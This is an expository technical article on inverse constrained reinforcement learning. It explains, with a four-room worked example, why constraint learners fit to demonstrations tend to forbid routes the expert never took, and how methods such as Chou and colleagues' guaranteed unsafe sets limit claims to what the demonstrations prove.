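# Which constraints can be identified from demonstrations, and why learners forbid too much

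## Inferring constraints from an expert's behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) starts instead with demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert who already does the task well. From these, a learner tries to infer which states or actions the expert was avoiding. The expert may be a human driver, a person walking across a room, or another program.

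A demonstration only contains what the expert did. A route the expert never took may be dangerous or just slow, and the recording looks the same either way. Most of the disagreement in the field is about what a learner should conclude about such routes.

### Why learn a rule instead of writing it down

Some constraints are easy to specify, such as a numerical limit on the torque in a robot's joints. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the harder example of a household robot that has to make toast or clean the dishes. Its owner would be upset if it broke the plates, but would probably never think to forbid it, since a human helper already knows not to. Even an owner who thought of the rule would still have to express it mathematically. Driving constraints are also hard to specify. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in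 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) points out that human drivers settle on an implicit speed limit and a minimum gap to other cars based on the traffic, the weather, the rules of the road and social norms. Nobody has a formula for these limits, but a learner can observe many drivers who follow them.

An older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, also learns from watching, but it recovers a reward function, meaning a score for each action that would make the expert's behaviour the best available. One could fold a safety rule into that score as a penalty. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think this a poor fit for requirements like not hitting pedestrians, which are more naturally prohibitions than deductions from a score. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement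 Learning*, add a practical reason. Most tasks have the form "do this, and don't do those other things", and the "do this" half is usually easy to write as a simple reward. So ICRL takes that half as given and learns only the prohibitions. (Whether a learned prohibition also carries over to new settings better than a learned penalty is a matter of dispute.)

Anwar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a cartoon. Two bridges lead to a goal, and the agent earns more reward the faster it arrives. In the real world, a lion sits on the lower, shorter bridge, but the simulator where the agent trains has no lion. An agent that only maximises reward in the simulator will learn to take the lower bridge, and in the real world the lion will eat it. An agent that has watched the expert take the longer bridge can infer that something is wrong with the shorter one without knowing about the lion.

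An example with four rooms instead of two bridges shows what can go wrong with that inference. An agent must get from a start to a goal through exactly one of the rooms A, B, C and D, and its reward is minus the length of the route.

| Room | Route length | Reward | True status | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | forbidden | |
| B | 4 | −4 | allowed | takes this route |
| C | 5 | −5 | allowed | |
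| D | 6 | −6 | allowed | |

The learner sees the lengths and the expert's choice, but not the "true status" column.

### The problem the expert is solving

The usual model of such an expert is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each move between states under each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward *r*(*s*,*a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*, and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The constraint consists of a cost function *c*(*s*,*a*) and a threshold ε on how much cost may build up. Cost here means only the quantity that the rule limits, not the length of the route or anything else the expert is trying to optimise. In the example, entering A has cost 1 and entering any other room has cost 0.

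A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Write *J*ᵣ(π) for the expected discounted total of reward under that policy and *J*꜀(π) for the expected discounted total of cost. The expert, by assumption, solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le \varepsilon .$$

If costs are never negative and ε is zero, the constraint is hard, like the rule about room A, and the policy must never enter a state or take an action that carries a cost. A positive ε gives a soft constraint, which limits only the average. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, explain the difference with an energy budget of 3 units. Under a hard constraint no trip may use more than 3, while a soft constraint allows a trip to use 5 as long as the average across trips stays at 3 or below. They prefer soft constraints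 for highly random environments, where the probability of a violation can rarely be reduced to zero.

One more definition does a lot of work. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P^{\pi}(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

With a single choice to make, as in the four rooms, occupancy is the probability of each route, so the expert's is 1 for B and 0 for the rest. Apart from the constant factor 1−γ, *J*ᵣ and *J*꜀ are the sums of reward and cost over all state-action pairs, weighted by occupancy. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) uses this fact to rewrite the CMDP as a linear program, though it studies the reverse problem, where the constraint is known and the reward is not. The same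 fact makes constraints harder to infer, because a pair that the expert never visits has weight zero, so its cost can take any value without changing the expert's total.

To solve a CMDP in practice, algorithms usually fold the constraint into the objective. The result is the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-\varepsilon\bigr),\qquad \lambda\ge 0 .$$

The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. The algorithm chooses the policy that maximizes *L* and the λ that minimizes it, so λ rises while the policy's expected cost is above the threshold and falls, though never below zero, while it is under. Kim and colleagues' routine trains a policy on the reward *r* − λ*c*, measures its expected cost, adjusts λ in proportion to the difference between that cost and the threshold, and trains again. In the four rooms, A is worth −2 − λ to the agent and B is worth −4, so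 the agent chooses A when λ is below 2 and B when it is above 2.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, for a general class of policies, maximising the penalised reward *r* − λ*c* with the right λ gives the same optimal value as solving the constrained problem directly. However, it may not recover the right policy. Suppose a soft rule allowed A on one trip in four. The best policy would then take A a quarter of the time and B otherwise, for an average length of 3.5. The correct λ is exactly 2, but A and B then tie, so an agent maximising only *r* − λ*c* would have no reason to stop at a quarter. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this problem disappears once the objective includes a strictly convex regulariser, such as a bonus for randomness in the policy. The constrained problem then has the same solution as an ordinary one with a modified reward.

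### How a learner is usually trained

All of that assumes the cost function is known, but the learner has to find it. The standard method, which Anwar and colleagues introduced for large and continuous problems, alternates between guessing a constraint and testing what an agent would do under it.

1. A neural network gives every state-action pair a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means allowed and 0 means forbidden. The cost of a pair is 1 minus its score. The network starts out with random weights.
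2. A policy trains to maximise the known reward while keeping its expected cost under a threshold. Anwar and colleagues want a hard constraint but set this threshold slightly above zero, because the network never outputs a score of exactly 1 and no policy could meet a threshold of zero.
3. The learner runs the policy and collects its trajectories.
4. The network updates so as to tell these trajectories from the expert's. Scores go up on pairs that the expert visited and down on pairs that the policy visited. Where the two overlap equally, the pushes cancel.
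5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the policy behaves like the expert.

The loop works best when the policy always takes the single best route open to it. Take such a policy in the four rooms and suppose, for simplicity, that the network starts by allowing everything. The policy goes through A because that is the shortest route, while the expert went through B. The update lowers the score of A and raises that of B. Once A's score is low enough, the policy switches to B, matches the expert, and training stops. Neither the policy nor the expert ever goes through C or D.

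Gaurav and colleagues keep the policies from earlier rounds and look for a cost function that assigns a high cost to the whole collection while keeping the expert within the threshold. They found that learning slows when the policy's behaviour overlaps with the expert's, because the updates push the cost of the shared states up and down at once, so they give less weight to trajectories that resemble the expert's. Kim and colleagues describe the loop as a game between a policy player and a constraint player, and set the threshold to the expert's cost under the current guess of the constraint. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) builds on their version.

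The loop is slow because it runs a full round of reinforcement learning every few updates of the constraint. Anwar and colleagues save time by reusing trajectories from an older policy, reweighted to account for the difference between the old and new policies, until the two differ too much. A more serious worry is that a policy may try out forbidden rooms during training, which is harmless in a simulator but might do harm on a physical robot. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, object to the usual loop for this reason. They also note that the main offline alternative, which learns from a fixed dataset, still needs recordings of policies that may have broken the constraint. Their method fits a model of the local dynamics to the safe demonstrations and uses it to generate higher-reward behaviour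 near the expert's, without having to carry that behaviour out.

### What the learner takes for granted

Nearly all of this work assumes that the learner knows the reward and that the expert is safe and close to optimal.

The learner needs to know the reward, even though the aim is to learn from someone whose motives are partly hidden. Gaurav and colleagues explain that from behaviour alone it is hard to tell whether someone is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward, or doing both. An expert who walks through B might be avoiding A, or might like B. If the learner may invent any reward, "the expert likes B" explains every demonstration and no room has to be off limits. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also describes the assumption as a simplification that researchers make for the sake of identifiability, and reviews a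 smaller body of work that tries to learn reward and constraint together.

Scobee and Sastry offer two sources for a known reward. It can be generic, such as "get there quickly" or "use little energy", or it can be learned from behaviour in an earlier period when the constraint was absent. In one experiment, they learned a reward from people walking through an empty space, then put an obstacle there and inferred its presence from how people walked afterwards.

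An avoided route is evidence of a constraint only if we assume the expert is near-optimal. If the expert picked rooms at random, we could learn nothing about room A from the choice of room B. Few authors require the expert to be perfect. Scobee and Sastry assume a noisily optimal expert, who is more likely to take better routes but sometimes takes worse ones. Kim and colleagues require the expert to be safe but not necessarily optimal.

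The safety of the demonstrations matters because Scobee and Sastry's method can find a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. If a thousand demonstrations avoid room A but one passes through it, the method rules out that A is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work. Gaurav and colleagues see tolerance of occasional violations as one of the advantages of soft constraints.

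### Four rules that fit one expert

Now apply the assumptions to the four rooms. There are sixteen possible sets of forbidden rooms, counting the empty set. The expert is safe and went through B, so B is allowed, and that leaves eight. The expert is also optimal and the learner knows the lengths, so A must be forbidden, or else the expert would have taken a route of length 2 instead of 4. That leaves four:

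- {A}
- {A, C}
- {A, D}
- {A, C, D}

B is the best remaining route under all four entries in the list. The expert would have gone through B whether or not C and D were open, because both are longer. If this expert always takes the best permitted route, a thousand more recordings of the same task would all show trips through B and would not eliminate any of the four entries.

Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also sort policies by whether they earn more or less than the expert. A policy that earns more must break the constraint somewhere, so it helps identify what is forbidden. They don't use policies that earn less to enlarge the constraint, because those policies give no reason to forbid anything. Kim and colleagues note that when two constraints differ only on states the expert never visits, it isn't clear how to choose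 between them.

Demonstrations identify a constraint if they rule out every other candidate, except those that differ from it in a stated and harmless way. The standard example of a harmless difference is scale. Gaurav and colleagues note that multiplying the cost function and its threshold by the same number gives an equivalent constraint. A cost of 1 for entering A with a threshold of 0.25 permits exactly the same policies as a cost of 4 with a threshold of 1, in this task and in any other.

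The four sets above lead to the same behaviour on this task but not on others. For example, on a task where C is the shortest of the safe routes, an agent constrained by {A} goes through C, while an agent constrained by {A, C} goes around it. The demonstrations therefore identify whether A and B are forbidden, but not whether C and D are.

A learner still has to output something for C and D. The common fitting methods tend to forbid them, because ruling out routes the expert didn't take makes the route the expert did take look more probable. Researchers have responded by claiming only what the demonstrations prove, by preferring the smallest set of constraints that explains the expert's behaviour, by forbidding C and D until someone shows they are safe, or by watching the expert do other tasks.

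## Why forbidding everything the expert did not do fits the data

Many constraint learners search for the rule that makes the demonstrations most probable, which requires a model of how likely each route is under each rule.

### The likelihood of a demonstration

The maximum-entropy model, which they commonly use, puts the idea of a noisily optimal expert into numbers. Write *F* for the set of forbidden states or actions, and *R*(τ) for the total reward of a route τ. A route that breaks the rule has probability zero. Any other route has probability

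$$P(\tau\mid F)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z(F)},\qquad Z(F)=\sum_{\tau'\ \text{avoids}\ F}e^{\beta R(\tau')} .$$

β measures how closely the expert follows the reward. At zero, the expert picks among the permitted routes at random, and as β grows the expert approaches a perfect optimiser. The sum *Z*(*F*) runs over all permitted routes and makes their probabilities add up to 1.

Now take *N* independent demonstrations τ₁ to τ_N, none of which breaks the rule. Their average log-likelihood is

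$$\frac1N\log P(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N\mid F)=\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R(\tau_i)-\log Z(F).$$

The first term depends only on what the expert did, so the learner's choice of rule affects only the second. Each permitted route adds a positive amount to *Z*, so forbidding one makes *Z* smaller and the likelihood larger, unless the expert demonstrated that route, in which case the likelihood becomes zero. The best-fitting rule therefore forbids everything it can without contradicting a demonstration.

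Scobee and Sastry, who introduced this model to constraint inference, point out that if the learner may forbid any set of state-action pairs, the best fit always forbids every pair missing from the demonstrations. One of their test environments is a 9-by-9 grid with eight possible moves per square, which makes roughly 650 pairs. A trip of a dozen moves uses fewer than 2% of them, and the best fit to that trip alone would forbid all the others.

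They also give a more intuitive version of the same optimisation. The best-fitting rule forbids as much as possible of what the expert would do with no rule, without forbidding any demonstration. In the four rooms, with β set to 1, an unconstrained expert would go through A 83% of the time, B 11%, C 4% and D 1.5%. If the demonstrations never go through A or D, forbidding A improves the fit much more than forbidding D, but both improve it.

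The formula above is exact only when actions have predictable results. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) extends it to settings where outcomes are partly random and the expert weighs plans by their expected reward. Each candidate rule then has its own counterpart of *Z*, computed from the starting state. The method discards candidates that would exclude a demonstration, then picks the remaining one with the lowest counterpart of *Z*, so it is still biased toward forbidding too much.

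### Ten trips through the four rooms

Suppose a noisy expert with β equal to 1 makes ten trips, seven through B and three through C. The learner knows the route lengths and compares possible rules.

| Forbidden rooms | *Z* | Log-likelihood of the ten trips |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1629 | −24.85 |
| D | 0.1604 | −24.70 |
| A | 0.0275 | −7.08 |
| A and D | 0.0251 | −6.13 |
| any set with B or C in it | | −∞ |

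Forbidding A raises the log-likelihood by 1.78 per trip, or 17.8 in all. Forbidding D as well adds another 0.094 per trip, or 0.94 in all. The true rule forbids only A, so it ranks second, behind the rule that forbids both.

These two gains are very different as evidence. If some routes have a combined probability *p* under the current rule, forbidding them multiplies the likelihood of *N* demonstrations that all avoid them by 1/(1−*p*)^*N*. This factor is the reciprocal of the probability that *N* demonstrations would miss those routes by chance, so the fit improves a lot only when such a miss would be unlikely.

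An expert who was free to use A would avoid it on ten trips in a row about once in 52 million tries. Once A is off limits, an expert who was free to use D would do so with probability 0.09 per trip, and would avoid it on all ten trips 39% of the time. Someone weighing this evidence would be nearly certain that A is forbidden but unsure about D. A maximum-likelihood learner forbids both, because it picks the option with the highest likelihood in the table, however small the margin.

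Scobee and Sastry assume that all rules are equally likely before the data come in. After the ten trips, the rule that forbids A and D has a probability of 72%, and the rule that forbids only A has a probability of 28%. A learner that outputs only the most probable rule forbids D and leaves out the 28% chance that D is allowed.

### Noisy experts and strictly optimal ones

More data corrects the mistake about D, as long as the expert really is noisy. The probability that a hundred trips would all miss D is about 0.00008, and a single trip through D rules out any constraint that forbids it. With unlimited data, a noisy expert eventually takes every permitted route, so the learner can no longer forbid any of them.

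The expert can take a very long time to try a bad route. If there were a fifth safe room with a route of length 20, this expert would go through it about once in 13 million trips. Until that happened, the best-fitting rule would forbid the room.

In Scobee and Sastry's grid experiments, the method learned false constraints and also missed a real one. It adds constraints one at a time and stops when the next one improves the fit by less than a set threshold, which is one way to counter the bias toward forbidding too much. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the learned constraints could reproduce the demonstrated behaviour very closely even though many of them were false. More demonstrations reduced the share of false constraints. But in a test with 100 demonstrations, the method missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom-right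 corner, so an expert would hardly ever have made that move even if it were allowed, and the demonstrations would have looked nearly the same without the ban.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method in which the user chooses how confident to be that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one. With few demonstrations, the learned constraint is very strict and the agent earns little reward. If the reward is too low, the user collects more demonstrations, and the method can then loosen the constraint at the same level of confidence, but only if the new demonstrations contain something the earlier ones did not.

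A strictly optimal expert, which the model reaches as β goes to infinity, takes B on every trip. C and D then have probability zero whether or not they are permitted, so forbidding them no longer improves the fit. The four rules left from the earlier analysis, {A}, {A, C}, {A, D} and {A, C, D}, all give the demonstrations a probability of exactly 1. The likelihood is therefore not biased towards forbidding here, but it gives no basis for choosing among them.

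The error grows with more data if the expert is strictly optimal but the learner assumes noise. Suppose the learner keeps β at 1 while every demonstration goes through B. Each trip now adds 0.41 to the log-likelihood of {A, C, D} relative to {A}. After ten trips, the demonstrations are 59 times as likely under the rule that forbids everything except B as under the true rule, and after a hundred trips the log-likelihood gap is 41. The learner becomes more confident in the wrong rule because it treats the expert's consistency as evidence that C and D are also forbidden.

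A learner can also use the maximum-entropy model without assuming that the expert makes mistakes. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) treats the randomness as uncertainty about the demonstrator's reward function. On that reading, more recordings of the same expert may not help. An expert with settled tastes might take the same route every day, even if the learner doesn't know what those tastes are, so a thousand recordings might never include a trip through D. Recordings of people with different tastes would be more useful.

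### The same bias in neural training

With many states, a learner can't test sets of forbidden states one by one. Anwar and colleagues put their network's scores in place of the yes-or-no test in the formula, and multiply them along a route to score the whole route. Write ζ_θ(τ) for this product, where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, and *g*(τ) for the gradient of its logarithm, which is the change in the weights that raises the route's score fastest. The average log-likelihood *L* then has the gradient

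$$\nabla_\theta L=\bar g_{\text{expert}}-\bar g_{\text{policy}},$$

where the first term is the average of *g* over the demonstrations and the second is its average over the trips of the maximum-entropy policy under the current scores. This is the up-and-down push of the training loop described earlier.

In the four-room example, the gradient with respect to the logarithm of a room's score is the expert's frequency for that room minus the policy's. Suppose the network has already learned to forbid A and still fully allows the other three rooms.

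| Room | Policy's frequency | Push from the ten noisy trips | Push from an expert who always takes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.665 | +0.035 | +0.335 |
| C | 0.245 | +0.055 | −0.245 |
| D | 0.090 | −0.090 | −0.090 |

The noisy expert's three trips through C keep C's score from falling, but nothing keeps D's score from falling. With the strictly optimal expert, both scores fall.

The policy visits C and D because Anwar and colleagues add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out a policy's choices are. They add it because the likelihood formula requires a maximum-entropy policy. Without the bonus, the policy would not visit C or D, just as it did not in the earlier run of the loop.

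Kim and colleagues describe the same mechanism in their game between a policy player and a constraint player. If the policy is flexible enough, the entropy bonus common in policy training gives every reachable state some probability, so the constraint player gains by forbidding each state the expert didn't visit. They expect the resulting constraint to generalise poorly to a new reward, which is one reason they train on several tasks. Their game scores a constraint by how much more cost the policy incurs than the expert, rather than by the maximum-entropy likelihood. With the expert who always takes B, raising the cost of C from 0 to 1 still improves that score by 0.245. So the bias appears under either objective, whenever the policy does things the expert didn't and training rewards distinguishing the two.

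One response is to stop treating the policy's visit to a state as evidence that the state is unsafe. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) argues that a policy's trajectory contains an unlabelled mix of safe and unsafe states. It therefore treats only the demonstrations as known to be safe. The method first picks out the unlabelled states that look reliably unsafe, then trains an ordinary classifier on those and the demonstrations.

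Picking out the unsafe states is easier if we know how the safe states should be distributed. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) assumes that the safe states the expert visits more often are also the ones the policy visits more often. This is plausible when both are noisy in the same way, but it fails when a wandering policy is compared with a strictly optimal expert. The policy goes through C on a quarter of its trips and the expert never does, so C would look unsafe. The paper's method partly avoids this problem by generating comparison trajectories with a policy that maximises reward, and by treating a trajectory as a possible violation only when it earns more than the expert's. In the four-room example, this identifies only A as suspect.

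### What the shape of the network changes

The argument so far assumes that the learner can set each room's score separately. Real networks have limited capacity and tend to give similar scores to similar inputs, which can lead them to allow a safe room that would otherwise be forbidden, or to forbid one that would otherwise be allowed.

Suppose the rooms lie along a corridor and the learner may only choose a cut-off point, with everything to its left forbidden. If the order is A, B, C, D, then any cut-off that forbids A and allows B must also allow C and D, so the learner gets the true rule even from an expert who only takes B. If the order is C, A, B, D, the learner wrongly forbids C as well, because it is to the left of A. The restriction fills in what the data leave open, but whether the result is correct depends on whether the true constraint has the assumed shape.

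Constraint learning can work well when the learner is given the right form of constraint in advance. Kim and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot, the "ant", under a speed limit in one experiment and a boundary on its position in another. They restricted the learned constraint to a linear function of speed or of position, and in both cases it converged to the true one. Because the right form was built in, this result is little evidence that a flexible network could discover the form for itself.

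A large network is more flexible than the cut-off but less flexible than the table of separate scores. It can learn a safe region around the demonstrations if the training pressure is strong enough, and Anwar and colleagues warn that it will tend to overfit when data are limited. Where neither the expert nor the policy has been, the network extrapolates scores from nearby states. A safe room next to A may get a low score just because it resembles A, even if no trajectory went through it.

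Multiplying scores along a route can also forbid the route when every step scores close to 1. Liu and colleagues note that a cost of this form is stricter than adding up costs step by step. If a route has 100 steps and each scores 0.99, the product is about 0.37, so the route's cost is about 0.63, far above the near-zero threshold these methods use for hard constraints. Training pushes scores towards 1 along the expert's routes, but it doesn't do this for a long safe route that the expert never took.

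### When the agent needs a forbidden room

None of this matters while the agent repeats the demonstrated task, because all four rules lead it through B. In the small grid worlds that Liu and colleagues tested, most methods learned a policy that closely matched the expert's, even though the recovered constraint was usually larger than the true one. So comparing the agent's behavior with the expert's on the original task won't reveal the mistake.

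It shows up when the task changes. Say that someone locks room B, and later locks C as well.

| Rooms the learner forbids | Original task | B locked | B and C locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, reward −4 | C, reward −5 | D, reward −6 |
| A and D | B, reward −4 | C, reward −5 | no route |
| A and C | B, reward −4 | D, reward −6 | D, reward −6 |
| A, C and D | B, reward −4 | no route | no route |

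With B locked, the agent loses one unit of reward if the learner wrongly forbids C but still allows D. If the learner forbids both, the agent has no permitted way to reach the goal, although two safe routes exist. Kim and colleagues saw this kind of failure in a simulated maze, where a network trained on a single task learned walls that weren't there. Those walls would have stopped the agent from completing more than half of the maze's ten tasks.

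An agent with no permitted route may simply stop, which is inconvenient but safe. Forbidding too much can become dangerous if the agent has to reach the goal anyway. Suppose the learned rule gives A, C and D a cost of 1 each, and the agent maximises reward minus λ times the cost. With B locked, A is worth −2 − λ, C −5 − λ and D −6 − λ. Because the penalty is the same in all three rooms, the agent goes through A, the only unsafe room, however large λ is. A network that gave A a clearly higher cost than C could still steer the agent to C, but only if training had kept that difference while lowering both scores.

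## First view: assert only what the demonstrations prove

That agent ended up in A because its rule treated A, C and D alike, although the demonstrations prove only that A is forbidden. A learner can avoid forbidding too much by forbidding A and claiming nothing about C and D.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this idea into a method for robots. The learner knows the reward, how the robot moves, the limits on its controls, and the start and goal. Any trajectory that the robot could follow from start to goal within those limits, and that earns more reward than an optimal demonstration, must break the constraint that the learner doesn't know, because otherwise the expert would have chosen it.

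The argument works only for hard constraints. Under a soft constraint, such as an energy budget that single trips may exceed, a better trajectory might sometimes be allowed, so the expert's choice of a different one on a given day would not prove that the better one is forbidden.

### From better trajectories to an unsafe set

The method first divides the space that the constraint depends on into *G* cells, which may be squares of floor or ranges of another known quantity, such as the slope of the ground. Each cell *z* gets a variable *O*(*z*), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Each assignment of zeros and ones is a candidate unsafe set, so there are 2^*G* candidates. Those that fit the data make up the version space.

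The learner then needs some trajectories that beat the demonstration. A trajectory is a long list of positions and control inputs, and there are far too many to enumerate, so Chou and colleagues draw samples with a technique called hit-and-run. It treats each trajectory as a point in a high-dimensional space. Starting from one trajectory that beats the demonstration, it picks a random direction, works out how far it can move that way while still beating the demonstration, and moves to a random point in that range. After many moves, the samples spread evenly over the set of better trajectories. For a robot with linear dynamics and a quadratic reward, this set is an ellipsoid, and a quadratic equation gives the two ends of the range. In harder cases, the sampler finds the range by trial and error, and the samples take longer to spread out.

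The demonstrations and the sampled trajectories become the conditions of an integer program:

$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{demonstration } j} O(z)=0\quad\text{for every } j,\qquad \sum_{z\,\in\,\text{better trajectory } k} O(z)\ge 1\quad\text{for every } k .$$

No demonstrated cell may be unsafe, and every better trajectory must contain at least one unsafe cell.

A solver can find an assignment that meets these conditions, but that assignment may mark cells like C and D as unsafe even though the demonstrations don't prove they are. So Chou and colleagues test each cell separately. They require the cell to be safe and check whether the solver can still find a solution. If it can't, every candidate in the version space forbids that cell, so they add it to the guaranteed unsafe set. This takes at most *G* solver runs, which can be done in parallel.

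In the four rooms, the conditions are *O*(B) = 0 and *O*(A) ≥ 1. Assuming A is safe contradicts the second condition, so A is guaranteed unsafe. Assuming C or D is safe contradicts neither condition, so the guaranteed unsafe set is {A}, which matches the true rule.

### When a better route passes through two rooms

The example has been easy so far because each route passes through only one room. If we add a route of length 3 that goes through room F and then room G, the expert still takes B, at length 4, so the new route must break the rule too. But the learner can conclude only that *O*(F) + *O*(G) ≥ 1, which means that at least one of F and G is unsafe.

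These three possibilities combine with the four for C and D, so the version space now has twelve sets. If the learner forces F to be safe, the solver can mark G as unsafe, and if it forces G to be safe, the solver can mark F as unsafe. So neither room is in the guaranteed unsafe set, even though the demonstrations prove that the route through both is forbidden. If the expert walked through F on some other task, the learner could conclude that F is safe and G is unsafe.

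The same thing happens on any grid. If a candidate fits the data, it still fits after we mark another unvisited cell as unsafe, because a better trajectory may contain more than one unsafe cell. So to find out whether a particular cell could be safe, we can mark every other unvisited cell as unsafe and check whether the resulting candidate fits. It fails only if some better trajectory contains no other unvisited cell. A cell is therefore provably unsafe exactly when it is the only unvisited cell on some better trajectory. Only a visit by the expert can prove that a cell is safe.

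This makes a long trajectory weak evidence. Suppose it passes through *T* different cells, and the learner knows only that the first and last are safe. The trajectory then rules out only the candidates in which all *T* − 2 cells in between are safe, or 2^(*G*−*T*+2) of the 2^*G*. For *T* = 12, that is one candidate in 1,024.

Chou and colleagues get more out of a demonstration by moving one waypoint and keeping the others where the expert put them. If the altered trajectory earns more reward, the violation must be at the new waypoint, because the expert has already shown that the rest is safe. This rules out up to half of the candidates. When the reward adds up step by step, the sampler can work on a short stretch of the demonstration by itself, since any improvement to the stretch improves the whole.

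To see how much the inferred violations help, Chou and colleagues counted the possible unsafe sets in a 5 by 5 grid world. The agent can move in eight directions, and the expert takes the shortest path around a U-shaped obstacle. Before any demonstration, there are 33,554,432 possible unsafe sets of the 25 cells. The grid is small enough for the learner to list every shorter path instead of sampling them.

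| Demonstrations | Sets left, using safe demonstrations only | Sets left, adding inferred unsafe paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The numbers in the middle column are powers of two because each unvisited cell can be safe or unsafe. After four demonstrations, eight cells remain unvisited, which gives 2^8 = 256 sets. The shorter paths prove that six of the eight are unsafe.

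As with F and G, at least one of the last two cells is unsafe, so three sets remain. Chou and colleagues explain that no choice of start and goal would distinguish these sets, because no task has a path that beats the expert's and goes through only one of the two cells.

### How deep the proof reaches

An obstacle is usually many cells thick, and demonstrations can prove only its outer layer unsafe. Chou and colleagues' Theorem 1 makes this precise. If the robot moves a distance of at most Δ*x* in one time step, then every state that the demonstrations can prove unsafe lies within Δ*x* of the obstacle's boundary:

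$$\mathcal A_{\text{proved}}\;\subseteq\;\{x\in\mathcal A:\ \operatorname{dist}(x,\partial\mathcal A)\le \Delta x\},$$

where 𝒜 is the true unsafe set and ∂𝒜 is its boundary.

The proof uses the same reasoning as the example of F and G. To show that a state *x* is unsafe, the learner needs a better trajectory on which every other state is known to be safe. That includes the state just before *x*, which is at most Δ*x* away, so the boundary must lie between the two. The learner can't show this for a state deeper inside the obstacle, because any trajectory that reaches it must first land on another unsafe state, which could account for the whole violation.

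For example, suppose a robot moves at most 10 cm per step and the obstacle is round, with a radius of one metre. The demonstrations can prove at most that an outer ring 10 cm wide, or 19% of the obstacle's area, is forbidden. If the robot moves at most 5 cm per step, the ring covers just under 10%. Chou and colleagues state as a corollary that in continuous time, where there is no smallest step, the ring shrinks to the boundary.

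Theorem 1 gives an upper limit on what can be proved, and the proved set is often much smaller. If the reward is minus the path length, a demonstration that runs straight along a wall already has the highest possible reward, so it proves nothing about the wall. Chou and colleagues found gaps of this kind next to the long straight edges of a U-shaped obstacle. The two undecided cells in the 5-by-5 grid are also close enough to the boundary for the theorem to allow a proof, but with the given reward, no path would supply one. The robot's dynamics can cause the same problem. If only one sequence of controls leads from the start to the goal, there are no alternatives to compare with the demonstration.

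Errors can also arise because the method stores a trajectory as a list of points, while a real robot moves continuously. A sampled trajectory may cut through the obstacle between two of those points. The trajectory is then unsafe, but the only unvisited cell on its list may be a safe one nearby, which the method marks as unsafe. In a simulation of a car with limited steering, this put a patch of safe cells into the "guaranteed" unsafe set.

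Chou and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if the cells line up with the obstacle's edges and the list contains a point in every cell the trajectory crosses. If only the first condition holds, any wrongly marked cell is no farther from the obstacle than the robot could travel during the sampled stretch. When a later demonstration passes through a cell marked unsafe, they discard the trajectory that caused the mistake.

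### An expert who is only nearly optimal

People rarely take the best route, so Chou and colleagues also allow for an expert whose route is up to 1 + δ times as long as the shortest permitted one. A shorter route is then provably unsafe only if its length is less than the expert's divided by 1 + δ.

In the rooms example, the expert's route has length 4. With δ = 0.25 the cut-off is 3.2, so the learner can still prove that A is unsafe and that the route through F and G is unsafe. With δ = 0.5 the cut-off is 2.67, and the learner can prove only that A is unsafe. With δ = 1 the cut-off is 2, and the learner can no longer prove either, because an expert this careless might take B even if A were open.

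A learner watching people doesn't usually know δ. In one experiment, Chou and colleagues recorded people in a driving simulator as they steered around a box and between some trees. They treated any path less than 90% as long as the person's as certainly unsafe. As the length rose from 90% to 100%, they lowered the probability of being unsafe steadily from 1 to 0. Each cell then gets a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, and the result is an estimate with no guarantee. The estimate's error was the highest of all their experiments.

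### Which costs would explain the expert

When actions have random results, comparing fixed trajectories is awkward. Yue and colleagues instead compare single actions and ask which cost functions would make the expert's policy optimal. They call these functions the feasible cost set.

Their test uses a quantity called the reward advantage. Let *V*ʳ(*s*) be the expected total reward from following the expert's policy from state *s*, and let *Q*ʳ(*s*,*a*) be the expected total from taking action *a* first and following the expert after that. The reward advantage is

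$$A^r(s,a)=Q^r(s,a)-V^r(s).$$

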